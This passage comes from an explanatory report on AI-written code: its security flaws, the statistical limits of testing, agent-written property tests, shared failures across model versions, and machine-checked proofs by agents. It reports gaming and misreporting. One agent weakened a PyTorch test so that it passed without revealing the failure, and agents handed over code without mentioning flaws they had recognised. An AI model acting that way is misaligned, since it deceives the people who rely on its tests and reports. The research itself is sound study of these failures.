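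In both sets of results, OpenAI's progress also levelled off after GPT-5. Veracode scored GPT-5 at 70% in October 2025 and GPT-5.5 at 68% the following summer. In the tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the gap was slightly wider for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.

New models can also bring back old flaws or introduce new ones. GPT-4o's code never read past the end of an array in these tests, but code from its newest successors sometimes did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's code almost never allowed an integer overflow, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's had the highest overflow rate of any of the newest models.

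One new flaw appeared in a task that involved searching a text for a pattern. Older models looked for the exact characters, while the newest leading models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the pattern as a regular expression, a formula for describing text. That makes the search more powerful, but an attacker can write a regular expression that takes so long to match that it ties up the server.

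### Why working code comes out insecure

Security flaws in machine-written code arise partly because requests often leave out security requirements. Someone who asks for a page that displays comments seldom adds that a comment might contain a hostile script. The model has to infer this, sometimes without the facts it needs. It may have no information about whether an earlier part of the program has already cleaned the text, or which files a user is allowed to open.

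Asking for secure code helps, at least when the relevant facts are available. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) added one general sentence about following best practice to requests for web backends, and all three agents they tested wrote substantially more secure code. Zhao and colleagues, working with older models, found that detailed security hints made code safer but lowered the share of code that worked by seven percentage points.

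Training is another likely cause. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) argues that models learn to write insecure code from the old public code they train on, and that training rewards code for passing functional tests. The insecure database query above would pass such tests as easily as the secure one. Both explanations are plausible, but Veracode largely inferred them from the models' output. It thinks old code may explain why only 30% of the Java results were secure, compared with 63% for Python.

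How often the code is flawed also depends on the language's libraries. In one task, a program has to check the signature on a login token. Of the working Go programs, 73% had a flaw that let the token's sender choose the signing method, compared with 4% of the working Python programs. Santos de Moura and colleagues traced the difference to Python's library, which will not read a token unless the programmer specifies the signing method to accept.

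Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how surrounding code affects the code that models write, and they tested some of the most recent models. They took known memory errors in real C and C++ projects, deleted the code around each error, and asked an agent to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project served as an example. The agent was given the same task in two versions of the project, but the example included the necessary safety check in only one of them.

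GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the error in 91% of its attempts with secure examples and 42% with insecure ones. All five models in the experiment, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, showed a difference of 25 to 49 percentage points. A warning not to copy bugs from existing code reduced the difference but did not remove it.

The experiment covered only 20 places in five projects, all chosen because similar code existed nearby, so the effect in ordinary work is probably smaller. In web applications where the nearby code was unrelated to the task, insecure nearby code lowered the share of working, secure programs by only 3.4 percentage points. But large projects contain a lot of similar code, and each copied flaw becomes another example for the next agent.

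A lack of security knowledge cannot fully explain these errors. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable C and C++ code for bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the flaw in 64% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 76%. When handing over the finished code, however, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in only 12% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A separate review would catch many of the flaws but miss roughly a quarter to a third.

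### Concurrent code

These rates mostly leave out the timing errors that make concurrent programs difficult for people. A single request can trigger any of the four flaws Veracode tested for, and any of the seven kinds Sun and colleagues looked for in web applications.

Suppose a shop's website has a discount code that works once. The program checks that the code is unused, grants the discount and then marks the code as used. If two requests arrive together, both can pass the check before either marks the code as used, and both customers get the discount. A test that sends requests one at a time will always pass. This is the same error as the lost update with the shared counter, and a benchmark could count a program that contains it as both working and secure.

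To measure such errors, a tester has to force particular interleavings or use a tool that detects unsafe access to shared memory. For parallel numerical code, the tester also has to check that the code uses several processors as instructed, because code that uses only one could still produce the right answer.

### Errors in deterministic generators

A deterministic generator, by contrast, repeats an error every time it applies the faulty rule, so a single wrong rule can do a great deal of damage. Suppose a generator translates a block that averages two whole numbers into (a + b) / 2, the expression that caused an overflow bug in binary search. Every program with that block then has the same bug, including programs already running in vehicles or aircraft. Compilers have had bugs of this kind too.

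But the fault is in a single rule. An engineer who finds it can work out which existing programs are affected, correct the rule, regenerate those programs and add a test that protects all later output from the same fault.

Almost every language model consistently writes code that leaves line breaks in log messages, but the model contains no rule that a company could correct to fix this. The company has to retrain the model or add instructions and checks around it, and retraining to fix one flaw may bring back another.

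Fixing the library that the generated code uses is often the closest equivalent to fixing the generator. Some tasks in the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues involved loading untrusted data in a text format called YAML. Of the working Python programs, 80% were insecure, mostly because they used an unsafe loading function that the task had supplied. None of the working JavaScript programs were insecure, because the JavaScript library loads the data safely by default.

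## How much can testing show about generated code?

Testing finds many errors in machine-written code, and language-model agents now write useful tests. But no practical amount of testing can show that a program meets the one-in-a-billion failure limit for airliners. This follows from simple arithmetic and holds whether a person or a machine wrote the code.

### Three billion hours

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is then

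e^(−λT)

If the failure rate λ is 3/T per hour, the probability of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−3), or about 5%. At any higher rate the probability is lower, so after T hours without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T. A thousand hours without a failure supports an upper limit of three failures per thousand hours. To support a limit of one failure per billion hours, the program has to run without a failure for about three billion hours, or 342,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the international safety standard IEC 61508 that gives the same figure, and 4.6 billion hours for 99% confidence.

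The calculation assumes that test inputs arrive in the same proportions as in real use, that the tester notices every failure, and that the program does not change. If an agent fixes a bug after 900 hours, the count goes back to zero, because the fix may have introduced something worse. This is a serious limitation for code that agents rewrite often.

In 1993 two pairs of researchers looked for ways around this limit, and neither found one. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered whether a curve fitted to a program's falling failure rate as a team removes bugs might predict when the program will be good enough. They tried this on data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as six bugs were removed. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, as flight controls do, the curve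 predicted that the program would meet the target once 23 bugs were gone, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for very slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough to meet the same target.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from what a tester believes before the test. For a tester with no prior opinion, the probability that a program will run for another t hours, after T hours without a failure, is

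T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance that the software will run another 1,000 hours without one. A tester who has only 1,000 failure-free hours but wants even odds of a million more must have believed before testing began that the software was that reliable.

A good record with earlier projects helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, the estimated chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so a code generator with that record would still have an estimated 1 in 12 chance of failing on the next project.

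### Disputes about the limit

Daniels and Tudor reject the idea that software has a constant failure rate. In one of their examples, a program has a counter that can hold numbers up to 65,535, so it works 65,535 times and fails the next time. Another program mishandles 29 February. It could run without failing for about 35,000 hours, from March 2016 until 29 February 2020. They put more trust in a disciplined development process, and cite nearly 30 years of safe service by aircraft software developed under the industry's standard.

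Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, answered that tests of a date-dependent program have to include the dates it will handle in use, and that leaving them out is a textbook mistake. They also pointed out that 30 years of safe flying is itself statistical evidence, but became available only after the aircraft had entered service. Both sides agree on the main point, that testing cannot establish a rate of one in a billion in advance.

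Testing can establish less demanding failure rates. The computer-based primary protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was allowed to fail up to once in a thousand demands because a separate hard-wired system backed it up. Engineers eventually used statistical testing to show that it met this limit. By the same arithmetic as before, about 3,000 representative demands without a failure are enough for 95% confidence.

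Faster computers also raise the limit on testing. Ten thousand machines, each simulating a system at 34 times its real speed, would simulate 342,000 years of operation in about one year. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that fast simulation makes very long tests feasible, but argue that the main doubt is then about the test equipment. A simulator might leave out the conditions that cause failures. The oracle, the part of a test that decides whether an answer is right, might accept wrong answers, and with enough computing power its trustworthiness matters more than the number of tests.

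Another reply is to estimate instead the probability that a program will never fail in a given environment. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, consider programs simple enough that this might be true. Every failure-free test makes perfection a little more probable, and so does evidence that the program has no bugs, such as a proof. This approach suits a small shutdown system much better than a large program, which almost certainly has some fault.

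### Finding more bugs with fewer tests

Testers who want to find bugs rather than estimate a failure rate can choose inputs that are likely to trigger them. They find more bugs per test this way, but learn little about how often the program would fail in normal use.

Coverage criteria measure how much of a program the tests run. Line coverage counts the lines run, and branch coverage counts the decisions that have gone each way. Aviation rules require such measurements for critical software, but high coverage is a weak guarantee of correctness. For example, searching the array [10, 20, 30] for 30 and then for 15 runs every line of the binary search that overflows on large arrays, and sends every decision both ways. Both searches return correct answers because the array is too small to trigger the overflow.

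Mutation testing measures whether the tests would detect a mistake. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing `high := mid - 1` with `high := mid - 2`, and runs the tests again. The searches for 30 and 15 still give the right answers, so these tests would miss that bug. A search for 10 catches it, because the altered program reports that 10 is not in the array. Some changes don't affect the program's behavior, so a person has to check whether each change that no test catches is a real bug.

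*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) applies both measures to tests for 224 programming problems. One language-model agent wrote scripts that generated the inputs, and another checked that the inputs obeyed each problem's rules. The expected answers came from human-written solutions. With occasional manual additions, the tests covered 94.8% of branches on average and caught 86.1% of the planted changes.

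Property-based testing replaces individual expected answers with a rule that every answer must obey. The tester writes a generator that produces valid inputs and an oracle that checks the rule. For a sorting function, the rule might be that each element of the output is at least as large as the one before it. A function that sorts correctly but loses half the elements would still pass, so a second rule must require the output to contain exactly the same elements as the input. When a test fails, the tool searches for a smaller input that also fails, which makes the bug easier to understand.

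Deterministic simulation applies random testing to distributed systems. All the machines run inside a single program, with a simulated network, clock and disk. A random-number generator determines which message arrives next and which machine crashes. The generator's starting number, or seed, fixes all these choices, so a developer can replay a failure exactly by reusing the seed. The method is well suited to finding the kind of failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, most of which needed only a few machines but a particular order of events. It cannot produce kinds of disk or network faults that the simulation leaves out.

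### Tests written by agents

Property-based testing has been less popular than testing with examples because good properties are hard to think of. Agents can find them in documentation and code. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads a Python module, proposes properties, writes and runs the tests, and decides whether each failure is a real bug. They ran it on 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports.

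Maaz and colleagues read 50 of these reports, drawn from the 80% that a language model had scored highest. They judged 28 to be valid bugs and 16 to be worth sending to the developers. The cost was about $10 per valid bug. One of the bugs was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function that should never return a negative number sometimes did. According to another report, a function for the date of Easter did not always return a Sunday. The developers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar, but agreed that it was confusing.

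In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave the same agent a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and harder targets, including compilers, databases and system software. One target was cronie, a Unix program that runs jobs on a schedule. Its manual allows a job to be scheduled for every second day of the week, starting from Sunday. The agent wrote a generator for valid schedules and a 92-line program that followed the manual to work out when each job should run. For a job due on Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, cronie also listed midnight on Monday as a run time.

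From work on 742 features of ten programs, Naziri and colleagues reported 180 bugs:

| Developers' response | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed, new | 65 |
| Confirmed, but someone else had also reported it | 44 |
| Rejected | 3 |
| No decision yet | 68 |

Few bug reports were rejected because the failures were carefully filtered first. An agent discarded those it considered false alarms, and the researchers reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. In a separate sample of 30 unfiltered test failures, only nine were real bugs. A team that uses such tests will probably have to spend much of its effort on false alarms or trust another agent to remove them.

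Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes, hangs or similar breakdowns. The rest were wrong results, which a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would miss. But fuzzers also find crashes that the agent's tests miss. In 12 hours on the compilers GCC and Clang, a specialised fuzzer called MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent's tests found four, with none in common. The comparison favours MetaMut because the agent's tests concentrated on 30 features of each compiler, but the lack of overlap is a good reason to use both.

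Agents can also weaken their own tests. For one function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the agent reported a failure and then changed the test to stop generating the inputs that caused it, so the final version passed without revealing the failure.

In these experiments the agent tested existing software. When an agent tests code it has just written, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the test.

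### Shared mistakes

A second check is most useful when it fails independently of the first. Two checks that each miss one bug in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if they always miss the same bugs.

Researchers have studied this most closely in N-version programming, in which separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side and the majority answer wins. Butler and Finelli worked through the case of three versions that each fail on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two versions fail on the same input is about

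3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

If three versions of a program each fail on about one input in a million, and their failures are independent, a majority vote at one input a second will be wrong about once in a hundred million hours. If all three always fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't help, and the system gives a wrong answer about every 280 hours.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more. The versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. But two or more failed on the same input far more often than they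 would have if failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence. Many of the shared faults involved the same geometric calculations.

This can happen without the programmers copying from each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are tricky, and that each version independently fails on half of those and on no others. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%, of them. Instead, they fail together on a quarter of the tricky inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs and 100 times the predicted rate.

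Experiments of this kind can disprove that versions fail independently, but cannot establish it for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. A tester who then concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

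In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million further inputs. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

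Most of the faulty versions contained the same mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle that circle can be enormous even though a much smaller one would contain the points. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

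Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because one very bad version accounts for more than half of the single-version average, and the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Voting removed the unusual errors, so about 68% of the groups made no mistakes. Nearly all the rest failed on about 419 inputs, presumably because at least two members shared the mistake about circles, which voting could not correct.

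Nogueira and colleagues found a similar pattern on a wider range of problems. They asked 12 models, mostly older or smaller ones, to solve the 224 problems in five programming languages, and discarded programs that failed basic tests. The remaining programs had an average 88% chance of being fully correct. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. These gains were less than half of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

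Varying the instructions to the models made almost no difference, while combining different models helped somewhat. Errors coincided even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a problem for critical software, which tends to pass ordinary tests and fail on rare inputs. However, Nogueira and colleagues chose problems that were neither very easy nor very hard for the models, so their figures do not measure the failure rate of typical code.

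These results matter for tests too, because an oracle that calculates the expected answer is another version of the program. For example, if the agent had misread cronie's manual when it wrote its 92-line model, a program with the same misreading would have passed. Reviews may have the same weakness. The agents that Sun and colleagues asked to review their own code missed about a quarter to a third of its flaws, although that figure does not show whether another model would have caught them.

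A property that avoids recalculating the answer is safer. For example, suppose a circle has the line between two points as its diameter. Adding a third point inside that circle cannot change the size of the smallest circle that contains them all. A test of this rule would catch the shared geometric mistake without calculating the smallest circle for an arbitrary triangle. Somebody still has to think of the rule, ideally a person or a model that did not write the code.

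### Running the real system

A proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from it, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993. A test can run the compiled program on the actual processor, with the actual sensors and at full speed, so it can reveal a compiler error, a part that responds too slowly, or one of the Linux bugs that appear only when a hardware interrupt arrives at the wrong moment.

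Tests in realistic conditions can also reveal that the requirements are wrong. The Ariane 5 rocket reused software that had worked on Ariane 4 but failed on the new rocket's different flight path. A test that unfolded the Mars Polar Lander's real legs while the software was running could have shown the false touchdown signal before launch.

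## Can a machine write a program together with its proof?

Machines can write short programs together with their proofs, and did so long before language models existed. Language-model agents now do this for much larger software, but nearly all their big successes began with a specification that people had written. When an agent has to write the specification too, the results are much worse.

### Programs from proofs

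In *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1980), Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger treated programming as theorem proving. The specification becomes a claim that for every permitted input there is an output with the required properties. The synthesiser searches for a constructive proof, meaning one that shows how to find the output, and extracts the program from it.

Suppose the program must return the larger of two numbers a and b. The claim is that for all a and b there is a z such that z ≥ a, z ≥ b, and z equals either a or b. Try z = a. This meets the conditions if a ≥ b. If a < b, then z = b meets them instead. The proof has two cases, which become the two branches of the program:

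```
if a >= b then a else b
```

A proof by induction gives a recursive program in the same way. To prove a claim about a list of ten elements, the prover can assume it for shorter lists. In the program, that assumption becomes a call to the same program on a shorter list. The inputs keep shrinking, so the program terminates.

Finding the proof is the hard part of deductive synthesis. Many rules apply at each step and most don't lead to a proof, so automatic provers could derive only short programs without human help.

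### Learning from counterexamples

In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues replaced the search for a proof with a cycle of guessing and checking. The programmer writes a sketch, which is a program with holes, and the synthesiser fills them.

For example, a programmer might want to replace division by 8 with a right shift, which is faster on many processors. The expression x >> s moves the binary digits of x to the right by s places and drops those that fall off the end. The hole is s, and the synthesiser needs a single value that works for every unsigned 8-bit number:

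find s such that, for all x from 0 to 255, x >> s = x / 8 (rounded down)

The synthesiser starts with s = 0, which leaves x unchanged. A checker looks for an x on which this fails and returns x = 8, for which the program gives 8 instead of 1. The next guess must therefore satisfy 8 >> s = 1. Shifting 8 by one place gives 4, by two places 2, by three places 1, and by more than three 0, so s must be 3. The checker finds no failure among the 256 possible inputs, which proves x >> 3 correct for all of them.

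One counterexample was enough because 8 is informative. A checker that always returned the smallest failing x would return 1, then 2, then 4. The first rules out only s = 0, and the synthesiser would reach s = 3 on its fourth guess. The choice of counterexample affects the speed of the search but not the correctness of the result.

The method can also show that a sketch has no solution. With signed numbers, C rounds −1 / 8 to 0, but shifting −1 to the right normally gives −1 for every shift amount s. The counterexample x = −1 alone therefore rules out every shift, and the programmer has to change the sketch. For larger inputs, the checker uses an automatic solver instead of trying every value.

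### Fiat-Crypto

Web browsers already run code from a generator that produces proofs. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects many web connections, needs very fast arithmetic on numbers of about 256 bits, modulo a large prime. For one popular curve, the prime is 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Experts used to write this arithmetic by hand and rewrite it for each new prime and processor word size.

A 64-bit processor cannot hold such a number in one word, so programs typically split it into five pieces of 51 bits. After a multiplication, part of the result lies above 2²⁵⁵. Since 2²⁵⁵ and 19 leave the same remainder when divided by the prime, the program can multiply the upper part by 19 and add it to the lower part:

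a + 2²⁵⁵ × b ≡ a + 19 × b (mod 2²⁵⁵ − 19)

Andres Erbsen, Jade Philipoom and colleagues built the generator, Fiat-Crypto, and described it in *Simple High-Level Code for Cryptographic Arithmetic* (2019). They wrote general versions of these algorithms in Rocq and proved them once, for all suitable primes and ways of splitting the numbers. The generator fills in a particular prime and word size, simplifies the result into plain C, and proves that the answer stays the same. It also calculates how large each intermediate value can become and proves that the value fits, which rules out the kind of overflow that broke binary search. Google's cryptographic library BoringSSL, which Chrome uses, includes the generated code.

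The main danger of deterministic generators is that a wrong rule spreads to every program. This generator avoids that danger because the proof covers the rules. But it works only on a narrow class of programs, those that already have an exact and very short specification in mathematics.

### The write, check and repair loop

Language-model agents run a similar cycle on programs of almost any kind. The agent writes whichever of the specification, code and proof are missing, then uses the checker's errors to revise its work until the checker accepts it. The checker may be Dafny, Lean or Verus (an annotation-based verifier for Rust).

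An error from a proof checker is less conclusive than a counterexample. The input x = 8 proves that s = 0 is wrong. A failed proof may mean that the program or the specification is wrong, but often the proof just lacks a step.

One example comes from Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. A function reverses the decimal digits of a 32-bit integer and returns 0 if the result does not fit. Its loop repeatedly moves the last digit of one variable, cur, to the end of another, res:

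| Pass | cur | res |
|---|---|---|
| start | 123 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 | 0 | 321 |

The proof needs a loop invariant, and Claude Opus 5.5 found one: neither cur nor res is negative, and appending the remaining digits of cur to res, last digit first, gives the expected answer. After the first pass, for instance, cur is 12 and res is 3, and appending 2 and then 1 to 3 gives 321. The agent finished a proof of about 150 lines in roughly two minutes, on its third official check. An existing proof of the same function, which the agent had not seen, used essentially the same invariant.

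The feedback needs to be specific. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system that responds to a failed attempt with the line where the proof failed, the error message and the goal still open at that point. For example, if the agent tries to prove Q by citing the assumption P, Aria identifies the faulty line and shows that Q remains to be proved. The agent has access to its earlier attempts and may retry up to 30 times.

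Models prove more programs when they read the errors and revise a failed proof than when they start again each time. In *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved 20.5% of 200 programs with ten independent attempts at each, and 48.5% with ten rounds of repair.

Language models often invent facts, including in proofs. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *AlgoVeri* that models working in Lean frequently cited theorems that do not exist. Lean rejects such a proof because it cannot find the theorem. A sound checker accepts only valid proofs, so an invented step can force the agent to try again but cannot make a false claim pass. This means nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. This protection works only if the agent cannot change the claim or add its own assumptions, so these systems check for both.

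### Benchmark results

VeriContest, first published in May 2026, consists of 1,006 programming-competition problems in Rust, with specifications that experts reviewed and proofs that Verus accepts. It tests each part of the work separately and then all of it together. The best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.5, got these results with one attempt per problem:

| The model receives | The model writes | Solved |
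|---|---|---|
| Description | Code | 97.51% |
| Description | Specification | 57.16% |
| Specification and code | Proof | 13.82% |
| Description | All three | 6.76% |

Proofs were the main obstacle, but even with perfect proofs, the quality of the specifications would have limited the combined score to about 57%.

AlgoVeri, from February 2026, tests models on 77 textbook algorithms, with equivalent specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The model receives the specification and writes the code and the proof. With up to 15 rounds of repair, Google's Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% of the problems in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Lean leaves more of the proof steps to the model than Dafny does. Graph algorithms were especially hard, because their proofs depend on properties of the whole graph rather than of one step.

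Newer agents have beaten these scores when given the specification. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports completed proofs for 725 of the 782 programs in an older Dafny benchmark. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step procedure with which Claude Code verified more than thirty published algorithms, mostly on graphs. One tests whether a network stays connected after losing any two of its points.

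The largest change is on VeriContest, where Serbanuta and colleagues reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems needed for the 1,007 problems then in the benchmark. Three agents working in parallel took about 35 hours and cost $1,792 in total, and 71% of the proofs passed at the first official check.

Asymptotic, the company where the work was done, changed the original test by translating the specifications and programs into Lean and having the agents write Lean proofs instead of Verus proofs. The translated programs gave the right output on all 19,555 test cases the team ran. Tests confirmed 658 of the translated specifications. For the rest, the team relied on reviews, mostly by an agent, that covered all or a sample of each group. Translation errors could still have made some theorems easier to prove, but they seem unlikely to explain a rise from 14% to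 100%.

Progress is slower where the model writes its own specification. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. A model succeeds if its specification covers every requirement on a hidden list and its code satisfies that specification. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, succeeding on about 60% of the problems. A procedure that first listed the requirements and later repaired the code raised this to 65.5% overall, ranging from 85% in Python to 31% in C.

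Repairing the code could not make up for a poor specification. When DeepSeek V3.2, an older model, worked in C, repair raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60 out of 100, but full successes only from 8 to 11. When Qian and colleagues supplied correct specifications instead, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote code that verified for 391 of the 400 problems.

More complete specifications can also make the proofs harder. When another model, Kimi K2.7 Code, wrote more thorough specifications for the Rust problems, the number of programs it could verify fell from 91 to 60.

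In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) studied the same question using 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. Such reports are often vague, and the repair has to fit into a large program. They wrote a specification and a proof for a simplified model of each repair, using assumptions in place of functions that the repair calls but does not change. Tests and auditing agents then checked that the model matched the real code.

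Without a specification, Claude Opus 4.8 repaired 85.0% of the problems, as judged by hidden tests. Asking it to write a specification and verify its repair against it made no real difference, with results ranging from 83.8% to 85.6% depending on the verifier. When given a correct specification, it averaged 95.1%. Some of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but that information alone raised the score only to 88.2%.

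The hidden tests also missed differences in behaviour. Of the 425 repairs that passed them in the first run, 134 behaved differently from the developers' own repair on inputs that auditing agents found. Some of these may not be errors, since a vague report can allow more than one behaviour.

### Large proofs by agents

Aria's main target was Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. Experts can spend hours or days proving one of its harder lemmas (smaller theorems used in a larger proof). Kan and colleagues deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the library's four core parts, left the statements in place and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new proofs. The agent had no access to the internet or to earlier versions of the files.

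Aria proved every lemma, 79% of them on the first attempt. One took 28 retries, and another took nearly five hours. The whole run used about 380 hours of model time and no expert help. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas in a verification of parts of Rust's standard library. In a library about regular languages, it proved all 318 lemmas, while earlier systems had proved barely one in eight.

The original Iris proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues report that Aria's proofs differed from the originals, apart from trivial one-line proofs. Aria also proved all 72 lemmas they gave it from parts of Iris that nobody had yet ported to Lean. There were no Lean proofs of these lemmas to memorize, although similar proofs exist in Rocq.

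Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, worked on a complete program, the C compiler CompCert. It has a Rocq proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program allows. One expert directing many agents moved the compiler's verified core, about 149,000 lines, from Rocq to Lean in roughly six weeks. The Lean version has about 392,000 lines, and the agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list.

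The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most of the proofs for later. Other agents then compared the translation with the original. Their first audit found 1,091 theorems whose statements had become "True", which Lean can prove at once. The files had compiled without errors, so if the project had gone straight to the proofs, many of them would have been valid but would not have proved the original theorems. Checking and repairing the translation took about 59% of all the text the models processed, far more than writing the proofs did.

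Later, an agent could not prove a theorem about floating-point numbers but proved that the theorem's translated statement was false. The translation had left out two assumptions about the number format. The agents restored them and finished the proof.

### Why the results differ so much

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 12.5% of the proofs in VeriContest and all of them in Aria, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference between the two kinds of test.

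Repeated attempts explain part of it. GPT-5.5's proof score more than tripled with ten rounds of repair. VeriContest's own reference proofs point the same way, because an agent using an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, drafted most of them. It had example proofs to work from, repaired its mistakes repeatedly and got help from a person when it was stuck. (Xie and colleagues discarded problems that still resisted, so the benchmark contains only problems that yield to this treatment.)

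But Aria proved 79% of the Iris lemmas before it received any error messages. The agent could read the whole library, which probably mattered more than error messages did, because it often found a similar lemma nearby and adapted its proof. In VeriContest, the models saw only the problem and one example from elsewhere.

People had also done much of the planning in Iris by dividing the theory into lemmas. Smaller lemmas are easier to prove. On its first attempt, Aria proved 75.5% of 49 Rocq lemmas and 90.3% of the 72 smaller ones that cover the same material in Lean, though the change of language may have helped too. Every Iris lemma was also known to be provable, whereas new code may have a bug that makes it impossible to prove correct.

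Agents do less well when they have to plan the proof themselves. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 Lean projects with the specifications written and the code and proofs missing. The best agent completed 27 of them, and ten were not completed by any agent tested. On the hardest projects, the agents tried to prove each property separately instead of building shared lemmas. *SeVerus* (2026) warns that benchmarks taken from finished projects may include helper proofs that a new project would not yet have.

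Human guidance helped in the CompCert project, although very little of it was technical. Of the expert's 1,071 messages, 951 organised the work and only three proposed a technical solution. The agents also had the complete Rocq proofs to follow, but 471 proofs were still unfinished when the expert stopped the automatic stage. The agents completed these in sessions that the expert supervised. *AutoSpec* (2026) reports that guidance not tied to any particular problem also substantially improved the success of coding agents in Lean.

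None of this help is enough if the model is too weak. Serbanuta and colleagues gave ten of their theorems to several models under the same conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 attempts, while its successor Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 48 of 50.

The remaining difference is who wrote the specification. In Iris, CompCert and VeriContest's proof task, people had already stated what to prove, and the agents only had to prove it or translate it. The results from Self-Spec and SWE-Proof suggest that writing the specification is now a larger obstacle than the proofs, at least for programs of moderate size.

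For some tasks, a specification already exists. A new compiler optimisation, for example, must leave the compiler's correctness theorem true. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the Lean version of CompCert produce faster programs. Without further human help, it chose, wrote and proved three new optimisations, and a set of 29 test programs ran in 11.7% less time than when compiled with the original CompCert. Two other models adjusted existing optimisations but added no new ones with proofs.

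*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) extends the idea to ordinary applications. An agent writes a faster version of a program and proves that it is equivalent to the original. The original serves as the specification, so any bugs in it become part of the specification.

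## What has been proved about software in actual use, and at what cost?

Formal proofs now cover an operating-system kernel, Signal's encryption of one-to-one messages, cryptographic code in Windows and on Apple devices, and test programs built from 123 open-source libraries. People wrote nearly all of this code. Language-model agents wrote many of the recent proofs, sometimes in weeks where people had needed years. But these proofs are far longer than the best human ones and often establish less.

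### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the few tasks that need full control of the hardware: sharing the processor among threads, controlling access to memory and passing messages between programs. Ordinary programs do everything else, so the kernel is small enough to verify. Its developers completed the first proof in 2009, using Isabelle.

The main theorem establishes refinement, which means that an abstract specification of the kernel allows everything the C code does:

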